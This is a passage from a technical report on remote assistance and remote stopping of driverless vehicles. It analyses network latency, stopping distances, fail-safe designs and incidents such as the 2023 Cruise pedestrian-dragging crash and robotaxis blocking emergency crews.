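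Companies could also test the check directly. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. It could replay such recordings in simulation, give the software wrong answers and count how many it refuses. With 300 wrong answers, a measured refusal rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Waymo says it validates the software's ability to refuse unsafe path suggestions with every release, so it may already have much of what this test needs.

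The test should compare scenes in which the car requested help with similar scenes in which its confidence was high. If the software rejected wrong human answers equally often in both, the concern that the veto is weakest when the car requests help would be mistaken. If it rejected 95% of wrong answers in the high-confidence scenes and 40% in the scenes where the car requested help, an overall average would hide this weakness.

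A similar experiment could test the agents. Researchers could show them the same recorded scenes while randomly varying whether the prompt asks for a yes/no answer or a description, whether other cars drive past the bus, and whether the workload is light or heavy. Running the software on those scenes would show how often it and the agents were both wrong about the same scene.

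## Whether a remote stop arrives in time

A remote operator's order to stop a vehicle is useful only if it takes effect before the vehicle reaches the danger. At 35 mph a car travels 15.6 metres per second, so an order that is correct when the operator gives it can be too late by the time the brakes respond.

### Five delays and a braking distance

Suppose a car is approaching a fire hose that its software has failed to recognise. Five delays pass before a remote order slows the car:

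- *Noticing.* Someone has to be looking at video from this car and see the hose.
- *Video uplink.* The camera records the scene, a computer compresses the images, and the network carries them to a screen in the control room.
- *Decision.* The operator works out what the object is, decides that the car must stop and presses the button.
- *Command downlink.* The order travels back to the car.
- *Actuation.* The onboard computer processes the order and the brakes build up pressure.

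The car keeps its speed throughout these delays and only then begins to brake. If v is its speed, t the total delay and a the deceleration,

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

*End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* similarly divides the delay into video latency, the network's round trip, and the reaction time of the human and the vehicle. It measures the first two but excludes reaction time, which can easily be the largest of the three.

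According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, information takes 300 milliseconds to get from Motional's vehicles to a remote agent and 80 milliseconds to get back. In a hypothetical stop, the operator is already watching the car, needs 1.5 seconds to decide, and triggers firm braking at 6 m/s². Actuation time is left out because it adds about the same distance whether the operator or the onboard system orders the stop.

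At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the car travels 15.6 × 0.38 = 5.9 metres during the two transmissions and 15.6 × 1.5 = 23.4 metres during the decision. It then takes 15.6² / 12 = 20.3 metres to brake, so it stops about 50 metres past the point where its camera first showed the hose. An onboard system that recognised the hose and reacted in half a second would stop the car in about 28 metres.

| Speed | Link | Decision | Braking | Remote stop, total | Onboard stop, total |
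|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.7 m | 6.7 m | 1.7 m | 10 m | 4 m |
| 35 mph | 5.9 m | 23.4 m | 20.3 m | 50 m | 28 m |
| 65 mph | 11.0 m | 43.6 m | 70.4 m | 125 m | 85 m |

If the hose lay 40 metres ahead of the car travelling at 35 mph, the onboard system would stop the car 12 metres short of it. If the car braked on the remote order instead, it would reach the hose at about 24 mph.

An operator who decided half a second sooner would shorten the stopping distance by nearly 8 metres, compared with 6 metres for a network with no delay. Clearer displays and better training may therefore speed up remote stops more than a faster connection would.

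The time an operator takes to notice the hose matters even more. The example assumes that the operator is already watching the right car, and if nobody is watching, no stop order is sent. Waymo's and Tesla's staff join only on request. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet, but they take no part in a car's decisions until it requests help. At 35 mph, the car travels another 15.6 metres for every second before someone notices the hose, or 156 metres in ten seconds.

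The onboard stopping distance applies only if the software has recognised the hazard. If it has not, a remote stop that takes 50 metres is far better than no stop. At 35 mph, the operator needs to see the hazard on camera from at least 50 metres away for the vehicle to stop in time.

### What the companies told the senator about delay

Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. The answers below combine the companies' letters with what they later told his staff.

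| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms to the vehicle | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff abroad (medians) | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms |

Tesla's silence matters more than Aurora's, because Tesla's operators can drive.

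The senator asked how long it takes a person to begin interacting after a vehicle requests help, and how long the vehicle takes to carry out the person's action. Most of the figures he received give just the transmission time. Only Waymo's "matter of seconds" covers the whole exchange, and the distance a vehicle travels in those seconds would make up most of any stopping distance.

The figures are also hard to compare. A median does not show how long the slower half of messages take, and the published figures do not show whether each company counted the time needed to compress and display video. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a Luxembourg road in which the network round trip took about 28 milliseconds, but the picture on the operator's screen was 202 milliseconds old on average. A company that quoted only its network delay could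 make its operators' view seem much more current than it is.

Markey's office criticises Waymo because connections to the company's staff abroad have two-thirds more latency than connections to its staff in the United States. Over a round trip, the difference is about 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 3 metres. That distance could determine whether the car hits someone, but it is small when the car needs 50 metres to stop. Waymo's two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency, which supports the company's claim that network routes affect latency more than distance does.

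Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds. A fast alert lets the operator start looking at the scene sooner, but they must still find out what the vehicle hit and whether moving the car would make things worse.

### Where the 300-millisecond warning comes from

The 300-millisecond warning that Markey's office cites comes from a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove remotely through several kinds of scene with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the 150-millisecond delay did not significantly impair driving, but the 300-millisecond delay clearly worsened it in difficult tasks, such as steering between pylons. People often coped with the longer delay in simple or slow tasks.

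The figure was therefore always an approximate limit. In slides from the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) listed 300 milliseconds as tolerable, based on a user study, and set 250 milliseconds as the maximum for the system he was assessing.

Other research sets a lower limit. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) cites emulator studies in which people could generally steer while the delay from vehicle to operator stayed under 100 milliseconds. Performance fell quickly beyond that, and steering became almost impossible above 500 milliseconds. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* argues that delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds are still risky, because drivers misjudge where the vehicle is and must mentally correct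 for an outdated picture.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays. Their 25 participants each completed five drives in a simulator, past hazards including a rolling obstacle, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty level crossing. In four of the drives, the researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay, with either poor or better video. The other drive had no added delay and the best video.

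The simulator had its own delay of about 413 milliseconds between turning the steering wheel and seeing the change on the screen, so the added delays brought the total to roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds. At the longer delay, drivers corrected their steering more often and crashed 2.29 times as often as at the shorter delay. But crashes were rare, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the true effect could be anything from a modest fall in crashes to a sevenfold rise.

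The study cannot test the 300-millisecond warning, because none of its drives had a total delay that short. It does show why researchers need to measure the whole delay, since reporting only the added 100 milliseconds would have made a system with a delay of about half a second seem fast.

In all these experiments, people steered and controlled speed continuously. A remote driver who sees the effect of a steering correction late tends to correct too much and then has to correct again, so delay can make the driving unstable. An operator who presses a stop button sends one command and has nothing to correct, so the only harm from delay is that the vehicle travels further before it stops. The added distance is the vehicle's speed multiplied by the delay, which is 4.7 metres for a 300-millisecond delay at 35 mph.

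The warning is therefore a poor basis for judging whether remote stops are useful. A delay that makes steering through traffic unsafe may be acceptable for stopping a car creeping into a closed road. Markey's office itself notes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

### When the connection slows or drops out

When an operator needs to stop a car, the video delay at that moment matters more than the average delay. In the Luxembourg test, Testouri and colleagues used a Kia Soul, a consumer 5G phone and an ordinary commercial network. They put a running clock in front of the car's camera, filmed it next to the operator's screen, and compared the two times. The delay ranged from about 150 to over 300 milliseconds, and they put the method's accuracy at around 50 milliseconds. The 100 readings covered only a minute and a half, so the test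 probably missed the worst delays.

Commands travelled much faster, with a command and its reply taking 47 milliseconds on average and occasionally peaking at 80 or 120. But the car's steering could lag up to 750 milliseconds behind the operator's wheel, mostly because of the steering system. The machinery in the vehicle can therefore take longer than the radio link, although Testouri and colleagues did not measure the brakes. They judged their system safe below 20 km/h.

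Fezeu and colleagues studied mobile networks in more detail. They recorded the sensors of a research vehicle over 1,748 km of driving, then sent the recordings over commercial 5G in Minneapolis to a server in the same area. Commands took roughly half as long to reach the vehicle as sensor data took to reach the server. Mobile companies build their networks mainly for people who download, and one operator's network averaged 527 megabits per second towards the vehicle but only 78 from it. That is enough for a single camera, which needs about 8, but not for four cameras and a laser sensor, which need over 300.

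This explains why Motional's video takes so much longer to arrive than its commands. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar difference on its test platform, where commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle and video took about 300 milliseconds to come back.

The delay in Minneapolis rose by about 48% when the radio signal fell from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the vehicle's phone switched back and forth between cells. An 85% increase would raise Motional's 300 milliseconds to 555 and add 4 metres to the stopping distance at 35 mph. Late images also delayed the ones behind them, so the operator could still be seeing old video for some time after an interruption. Fezeu and colleagues concluded that driving with one camera was feasible most of the time, but that an emergency could happen during a slow period.

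Their server was close to the vehicle, which makes the results look better than they would with a distant server. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) identifies the internet connection between the mobile network and the control centre as an obstacle to meeting the strictest requirements. A company with one control centre for the whole country cannot avoid using that connection.

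Researchers disagree about how much variation in latency matters. In Neumeier's simulator study, variable latency did not consistently make driving worse, while *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, calls long and variable latency an unsolved problem that makes effective operation nearly impossible. The two papers may be describing different conditions, since people can adapt to a delay that varies within a narrow range but not to a picture that freezes.

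For a stop order, the length of the interruption matters most. At 35 mph, a two-second dropout adds 31 metres to the distance the vehicle travels before it stops, more than the operator's decision time adds. A poor connection can also slow the decision itself. When bandwidth drops, the software compresses the video further, so the operator receives the picture later and takes longer to understand it. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which heavily compressed video significantly lengthened operators' reaction times.

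### Making sure the right command gets through

Engineers cannot guarantee the connection between the remote operator and the vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* points out that the connection depends on network masts and other users' traffic, which neither the vehicle nor its manufacturer controls, and that adding a second network does not remove the problem. Engineers can, however, control how the vehicle responds when a command arrives late or when it receives no signal.

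**Timestamps and expiry.** A vehicle can discard an old command only if it can determine the command's age. In the system that Testouri and colleagues built, each command carries the time it was sent, and the vehicle returns that time in its next message. The operator's computer can then measure the round-trip time using only its own clock. But the vehicle can calculate a command's age only if its clock agrees with the control room's.

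Alternatively, the vehicle could timestamp each video frame before sending it. The operator's console would attach the timestamp of the frame on screen to every command, and the vehicle could then use its own clock to calculate how old the operator's picture was.

Permissions to move should expire quickly, as May Mobility's commands do, but the same rule would be dangerous for stop orders. A car that ignored a stop order because it arrived three seconds late would continue towards a hazard that is probably still there. The car should normally obey a late stop order unless the operator has since withdrawn it.

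Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose an operator releases a car and a moment later orders it to stop, but the network delays the release. If the car obeys whichever command arrives last, it stops and then sets off again. Numbering the commands prevents this, and so does requiring every release to name the stop it ends.

An operator who sends a stop command needs to know whether the vehicle received it. Without an acknowledgement, the operator can only watch the video, which at Motional's speeds would show the car slowing no sooner than 0.38 seconds after the button press. A short acknowledgement from the vehicle can arrive much sooner. If none arrives, the console can resend the command, which does no harm because receiving "stop" twice has the same effect as receiving it once. Resending helps when an occasional message is lost, but not during a dropout, when every repeat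 can be lost too.

A stop order should take priority over other data, both on the network and in the vehicle's computer. The order is small and the link to the vehicle is faster than the link back to the operator, so priority on that link will usually save only a few hundredths of a second. There is more room to reduce the delay in the video sent to the operator. Fezeu and colleagues suggest dropping some images when the network is slow, so that old ones do not delay new ones.

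The control room can send the vehicle a small "alive" signal at regular intervals, and the vehicle begins to stop by itself if the signal fails to arrive for a set time. The vehicle has to detect a failed connection this way because the control room would need that same connection to report the failure. With a limit of half a second and immediate braking, a car at 35 mph would stop in about 28 metres, which is less distance than an attentive operator would need to stop it.

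The limit has to be longer than the network's ordinary delays. The 80-millisecond limit that Majstorovic and colleagues used on a private network would probably cause needless stops on a public one. Even a long limit could cause many. If every car needed the signal at all times, and the connection failed for longer than the limit once every 100 miles, Waymo's fleet in February 2026 would have made about 240 needless stops an hour. A citywide network failure could stop every car in the city at once.

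The signal is therefore most suitable while a vehicle depends on an operator, such as when it is following a drawn path or being driven remotely. At other times, a vehicle within its ODD can continue without the link. Waymo designs its cars to keep driving to a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if they lose the connection while an agent is helping. Whether these stops are safe depends on the road and traffic.

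If the modem in the control room generates the alive signal, the signal will continue after the operator's screen has frozen. It should instead come from the operator's program, and only while that program is receiving recent images. The screen should also show the age of the picture, because a frozen view of an empty road looks just like a live one. Even then, the signal does not show that the operator is paying attention. Tesla says its software detects inattentive operators, but does not explain what happens to the car when the software detects one.

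### Lower speed when the delay grows

A car can compensate for a longer delay by driving more slowly. If an operator has to be able to stop it within a distance D, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of

v = a × (√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

With 30 metres of clear road, braking at 6 m/s² and a total delay of 1.88 seconds, the limit is 10.8 m/s, or 24 mph. If a worse connection adds half a second, the limit falls to about 21 mph. A vehicle that measures its own connection can lower the limit without waiting for the operator to notice the problem.

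*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* reviews work by Neumeier and Facchi on remote driving. Their system plans routes only through areas with adequate network performance and adjusts speed to the network, taking into account the vehicle in front, the braking distance and any bends. Another method, the free corridor, requires the remote driver to keep enough clear road ahead for the car to brake if the connection fails. With a half-second limit on the alive signal, the corridor needs to be about 4 metres long at 10 mph and 28 metres at 35 mph.

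These methods work best if the car slows before the video deteriorates. Fezeu and colleagues found that the radio equipment showed signs of trouble well before the video software reacted. A car that used those signs could begin to slow while the operator still had a good picture.

Tesla's 10 mph limit is a cruder version of the same idea, since it doesn't change with the delay. On the assumptions used here, a car under that limit stops within about 10 metres of a remote operator's decision to stop it. That is still too far in a tight space, so remote drivers near obstacles need to go much more slowly. At 1 mph, a car rolls about 0.8 metres in 1.88 seconds.

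### A late stop in the wrong place

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph and is 40 metres from a junction when its camera shows an ambulance approaching from the side. The software has not recognised the ambulance, so the operator orders a stop. When the order arrives, the car is less than 11 metres from the junction but needs 20 metres to brake. It stops almost 10 metres into the 15-metre-wide junction, in the ambulance's path.

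Without the order, the car would have cleared the junction in under four seconds. The remote stop takes about four and a half seconds. The operator's decision was sensible given the scene on the screen, but by the time the order arrived, the car had moved to a position where stopping was wrong.

A stop order can specify where the car should stop. The operator could mark the edge of the junction as a line the car must not cross, as suggested earlier, and add what the car should do if it can no longer stop before the line. If an ambulance is approaching from the side, the car should usually clear the junction and stop beyond it. If a person is lying in the junction, the car should brake as hard as it can.

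The ADS should choose between the ordered stop and the fallback using only its speed, position and braking ability, so that failing to recognise the ambulance cannot lead it to cancel the order. In the example, it has 11 metres left and needs 20 to stop, so it would continue through the junction. This works only if the operator has time to specify the fallback, or if designers have already set a sensible one for each kind of place, such as a junction or a level crossing.

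### Which stops can come from outside the vehicle

A remote operator is well placed to keep a stopped car from restarting. If the car must wait for permission to move, a slow or broken connection only prolongs the wait. After a collision like the Cruise robotaxi's in San Francisco, the car should stay where it is until someone has looked at the scene. A faster connection would make little difference, because the operator would still need several seconds to work out that a person is trapped underneath.

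A remote operator who is watching can also stop a car that makes a mistake at low speed. If a car pulls away from rest at 1.5 m/s², an operator who spots the mistake as it starts to move can stop it within about 3.3 metres, assuming the same delays and braking as before. A stop that short would have kept the Waymo car in Austin from travelling far past the school bus.

But according to Waymo's letter to Markey, agents return to a general pool after giving advice, ready to help another car. A company could keep the agent connected for a few seconds, until the car has completed the manoeuvre. This would take more staff time per request, but it would give the agent a chance to correct a mistake. Other slow errors, such as driving down a closed road or circling a car park, may last long enough for a passenger or police officer to call the control room.

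Remote stops are also useful for halting a whole fleet. When a company discovers a software fault or a city begins to flood, a few seconds' delay hardly matters, and no single car has the information to make the decision. The order can give each vehicle a minute or so to find a suitable place to stop. In November 2025 Waymo took 12 days to update all the cars affected by its school bus recall, and a fleet manager could have suspended them in the meantime. A fleet-wide order must also allow for vehicles it does not reach at once, because many cars in one area share the same radio capacity and a power failure may disable the masts.

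The onboard system has to make any stop that must happen within two or three seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph, the car reaches that spot in 1.6 seconds. A remote stop order takes 1.88 seconds to arrive, even from an operator who is watching. The vehicle must also detect when it has lost its connection and respond to brake or sensor faults itself, because it may be unable to reach a person when these problems occur.

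At normal road speeds, neither the remote operator nor the onboard system can reliably stop the car for a sudden hazard that the software fails to recognise. The operator can stop it in time only if the hazard is visible early enough, the link is working and the operator happens to be watching. Better onboard detection or a lower speed would reduce the risk of a collision more than a remote stop button.

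## Whether stopping is the safe choice

The rule that either side may stop a vehicle is based on the assumption that a needless stop causes little more than delay. That is usually true when a car already stopped at the curb stays there. But a moving car that brakes for no visible reason may cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance or a railway line.

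### Braking is not always a minimal risk manoeuvre

A vehicle that loses its remote operator can brake in a straight line until it stops. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that this should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle has not analysed its surroundings, because it has to compare the dangers of the places where it could stop in order to minimise risk. Braking without this analysis may still end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other movement. The paper also quotes the British standards body's guide to remote operation, which calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

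Remote help can lead a car into a place where it may not be able to stop safely. Suppose a car requests guidance because roadworks lie outside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed to drive in). An operator guides it in, and the connection fails halfway through. The car now has to stop safely among workers and barriers, using software that wasn't designed for roadworks.

The paper's solution is to give remote operation its own ODD. Remote driving or assistance would be allowed only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition unaided. The onboard system that brings it there could be separate from the ADS and would not need to be able to complete the trip. For example, if an ADS could drive on a motorway only in dry weather but the stopping system also worked in rain, an operator could take over when it rained. If neither system worked in snow, the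 authorities might permit the vehicle in summer but not in winter.

Under this rule, safety no longer depends on a connection that nobody can guarantee. But remote operators lose much of their appeal, because they can't rescue a vehicle from every situation its software fails to handle. According to the paper, a vehicle with such a stopping system is also in effect a Level 4 vehicle, so a company could not use remote driving to avoid the difficulty of building one. Even under the paper's rule, driving outside these limits may be justified in an emergency, such as when a passenger is in imminent danger.

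The proposal is persuasive for vehicles at normal road speeds. But at walking pace, a car can halt within a metre or two, and stopping in place will often be adequate. Deciding what counts as adequate in each place is hard, and the paper leaves the design of the minimal risk condition open.

### When the car behind cannot see the reason

An earlier simulation study, *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025), quantified one danger of straight-line braking. In the simulation, a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. The starting positions and speeds came from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road with a 50 km/h limit. Removing pairs of vehicles that were not clearly following each other, or that had pedestrians or cyclists close by, left about 186,000 starting scenes.

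In each scene the front car immediately brakes at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The driver behind carries on for a fixed reaction time before braking. In one version of the model this driver brakes steadily at 3.41 m/s², and in the other the driver brakes more gradually and tries to stay 2 metres plus 1.6 seconds of travel behind the car in front. The researchers then repeated the runs with the front car braking half as hard.

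The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time | Firm stop, steady follower | Firm stop, gradual follower | Gentle stop, steady follower | Gentle stop, gradual follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

The paper takes its reaction times of 2 and 2.5 seconds from research and road-design guidance. Such values are meant to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical driver probably reacts faster, and the upper rows of the table are likely more realistic.

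Simple geometry explains why the rates are so high. If both cars travel at the same speed v and brake equally hard, the second hits the first unless the gap between them is at least

gap = v × τ

where τ is the reaction time. At 50 km/h and 2 seconds, that is 28 metres. A driver who follows 1.5 seconds behind has only 21 metres and would hit the stopped car at about 25 km/h.

If the front car brakes at half the follower's rate, the driver behind can match its speed while both cars are still moving. The gap needed is then

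gap = a × τ²

where a is the front car's braking rate. At 1.71 m/s² and 2 seconds, this comes to about 7 metres. But the front car now takes 56 metres to stop instead of 28, which is no use if someone is lying in the road 40 metres ahead.

Brettin and colleagues present the percentages only as evidence that such collisions are plausible, not as crash rates. They counted successive video frames of the same two cars as separate scenes and did not model how often connections fail or how often another car follows closely. They also left out automatic emergency braking in the following car, which could prevent many of the collisions.

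The simulated car had no ADS to detect the traffic behind it and choose how hard to brake, so a vehicle with a working ADS should do better. The danger remains when a remote order overrides the ADS, because the driver behind can see a red light or a pedestrian but not an operator pressing a button. This is a good reason to let the ADS choose the braking rate unless the operator has indicated an immediate danger ahead.

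### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

The clearest example of a vehicle injuring someone while trying to reach a minimal risk condition involved a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Cruise (2024) published two investigations of the collision, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

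At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph.

| Time after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
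|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car |
| 5.8 s | The software detected abnormal wheel movement and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car came to rest |

The car had dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, it could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

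Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the collision software placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it, so it treated the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact, but to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. Second, the car's map had the edge of the outermost lane wrong, so the software calculated that the car had to move over when it was already in that lane.

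A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

Remote staff could have done very little in the time available. If an operator had connected five seconds after impact, taken 1.5 seconds to decide and sent an order with an 80-millisecond delay, it would have arrived at about 6.6 seconds, when the car was already slowing down. An operator already watching at impact, with video delayed by 300 milliseconds, could have got an order to the car at about 1.9 seconds, just after it set off again, but nobody was continuously supervising it.

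Requiring a person to approve before the vehicle moves again after a collision would have removed this time pressure. Koopman argues that a brief wait is worth the disruption to traffic, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that such a wait could have prevented the dragging.

It is less certain whether a remote operator would have refused permission to pull over. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. Someone who had seen the woman hit and heard the bumps would probably have kept the car where it was. But Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor, based on information from the remote staff. An operator who thought the collision was minor might have approved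 the pull-over.

A request for permission to move should therefore require the operator to locate everyone involved in the crash. Koopman suggests that no vehicle should move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath it. If the operator can't find someone the car has just hit, that is a reason to keep the car stationary.

Moving a stopped car can be more dangerous than leaving it in place, even when it is hurting someone. The final stop left the car's rear wheel on the woman's legs. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff, through the car's communication system, to keep it there while they freed her.

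*When Stopping Fails* describes a collision in which a car ran over a pedestrian and pinned them under a tire, and says the car's sudden stop made the harm worse. If this is the Cruise collision, Exponent's account contradicts that explanation, because the additional injuries came from the car's movement after it first stopped. A designer who learned from this case that cars should avoid stopping in a lane would be more likely to repeat Cruise's mistake. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may already have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

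### Many cars stopping together

City officials had good reason to complain about stranded cars. In San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped close together in travel lanes and could not clear the narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as their safety rules required, but partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. *When Stopping Fails* reports both cases, as well as a power cut during which human drivers had to swerve round cars that had stopped abruptly.

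A vehicle that assesses only its own position will underestimate the harm of stopping when many other vehicles are also stopping. The first car to pull over may take the last free space at the curb, the second may then block a lane, and the third may block the whole street.

In the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, Waymo's cars also asked remote agents to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. Such requests can quickly overwhelm a control room. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars are driving in the affected area, each reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. With 70 agents, the control room can answer 140 requests a minute. Once a queue has formed, each car gets an answer only every 1,000 / 140 = 7.1 minutes and stands still for about five of them.

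Even if the company doubled its staff, the cars would still wait about a minute and a half at each signal. It would be more effective for a supervisor who had confirmed the power failure to authorise every car in the area to treat dark signals as four-way stops for the next hour. Each car would still have to check for traffic. One mistaken authorisation would affect hundreds of cars, so each authorisation should require a second person's approval and expire automatically.

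A rule that both sides must agree before a vehicle moves therefore needs an exception for shared causes.

### Blocking emergency crews

After a 2026 shooting in Austin killed three people and put 14 in hospital, a driverless car stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. First responders had to steer the car out of the way by hand. The car had hit nobody, so a collision record would not show the incident.

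San Francisco's transport agency has reported driverless cars blocking fire stations and entering emergency scenes. It also complains that emergency crews must follow a complicated procedure to take over a car. Witnesses at a California hearing in 2024 described a car that had blocked police on their way to a mass shooting.

These accounts come from *When Stopping Fails*, which lists 11 "AV stopping incidents" in a table. In seven, a vehicle (in one case a delivery robot) got in the way because it stopped or hesitated. In the other four, a vehicle moved when it should have stayed put or kept away, for example by driving off from police officers or through an emergency scene. A fleet that stopped less readily might have fewer incidents of the first kind but more of the second.

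The paper selects cases to identify technical problems and does not estimate how common they are. Some of its entries are general complaints from officials rather than single events. It says that cars in California obstructed first responders for a few minutes at a time and that the delays caused significant damage, but it does not measure the damage. The evidence is enough to show that the problem is real, but not to determine whether driverless cars block emergency crews more often than human drivers do.

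The paper recommends that vehicles learn to recognise human authority, interpret gestures and accept guidance from people. Better recognition would help a car avoid an emergency scene. Once a car is in the way, crews also need a simple way to move it, because they may not have time to explain the situation to a remote operator.

### "Stop now" and "leave, then stop"

A remote operator who sees that a vehicle is in danger may want it to halt immediately or to get out of its present position first. The better order depends on the risk of moving and the risk of staying. Let m be the chance that moving to a better place injures someone, r the chance per minute that the stationary vehicle causes an equally serious injury, and t the number of minutes before someone can remove it. The vehicle should leave first if

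m < r × t

Suppose a car has stopped in a live motorway lane, where the risk of staying, r, is 1 in 1,000 per minute, and a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to arrive. Waiting carries a risk of about 2%. If the way to the shoulder is clear and the risk of moving there, m, is 1 in 10,000, the car should move. On a quiet street, r might be 1 in a million per minute, so the risk of waiting 20 minutes is 1 in 50,000, and the same movement would be more dangerous than staying.

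After a collision like Cruise's, a person may be under the car, so m could be close to 1. The car should then stay put even on a motorway, and the operator should alert the emergency services and try to have the lane closed.

All these rates are invented, but the formula shows why no single kind of stop suits every road. By the same formula, a recovery crew arriving in five minutes instead of 20 cuts the risk of staying by three quarters, which weakens the case for attempting a doubtful manoeuvre.

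| Place | Main danger of standing there | When to stop now | When to leave, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | A rear-end collision, then a blocked lane | Someone or something is in the way, or the car has hit something | The lane is needed and the way to the curb is clear |
| Motorway | Fast traffic hitting the stationary car | The road ahead is blocked, or the car has hit something | The car can reach a shoulder or exit |
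| Rail crossing | A train | The car has not yet reached the tracks | The car is on the tracks and can get off them |
| Fire scene | Delaying crews or driving over their equipment | A hose, firefighter or casualty is close to the car's path | Crews have cleared a route out |

The motorway differs from the city street mainly because drivers need much more room to avoid a stationary car. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and the braking rate Brettin and colleagues assumed, a driver needs about 46 metres to stop from 25 mph and 196 metres from 65 mph. A bend or a truck ahead can easily hide a car 196 metres away.

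A car should not enter a rail crossing unless there is room for it on the other side. If it receives a stop order while on the tracks, it should clear them before stopping, either forwards or backwards. If it cannot move, the operator should get any passengers out and contact the railway, since holding the car still does not reduce the danger.

At a fire scene, a car may need an order to stop and then an order to leave. It should stop before it reaches a hose, then leave once a firefighter has shown it a safe way out. If the software treats the stop as final, the car becomes an obstacle.

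Unlike "stop now", "leave, then stop" depends on knowing that the way out is clear. If the vehicle is stopping because of a sensor fault or a misread scene, the ADS's assessment of the path is unreliable. An operator could check the path on camera, but cameras may not show what is close to the wheels or under the car.

The operator's console should therefore have separate commands for the two orders. After any suspected collision, the vehicle should reject "leave" until a person has accounted for everyone nearby. In other situations, it could follow the defaults suggested earlier for each kind of place. Before guiding a vehicle into roadworks or across tracks, the operator should check that it can stop somewhere acceptable if the connection fails. This check applies the proposed ODD for remote operation to individual manoeuvres.

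### Measuring how often stops cause harm

No published figures give the number of unplanned stops by driverless vehicles together with the harm that followed, so estimates can vary widely. The hypothetical fleet described earlier makes 240 stops an hour because its cars brake whenever they lose the connection. If one stop in ten happens with another car following as closely as in the drone recordings, that is 24 stops an hour. Using the simulation's figures, these would lead to about two rear-end collisions an hour if drivers react within one second (8%), and about 12 if they take two seconds (49%).

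Companies could replace these guesses with records of every unplanned stop, including those without a collision. The most useful details would be what triggered the stop, how hard the vehicle braked, where it stopped, how long it stayed there, and how close the vehicle behind was. Counting near misses would also help, since collisions may be too rare for comparing different kinds of stop. Even 30,000 recorded stops without a rear-end collision would show only that the true rate was probably below 1 in 10,000.

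A fleet could also test braking rates directly. When a stop is not urgent, the software could choose at random between two rates that engineers already consider safe, and measure how close the following car comes. This would show how real drivers respond, including those whose cars brake automatically. The test would exclude emergency stops, because the braking rate should not be random in an emergency.

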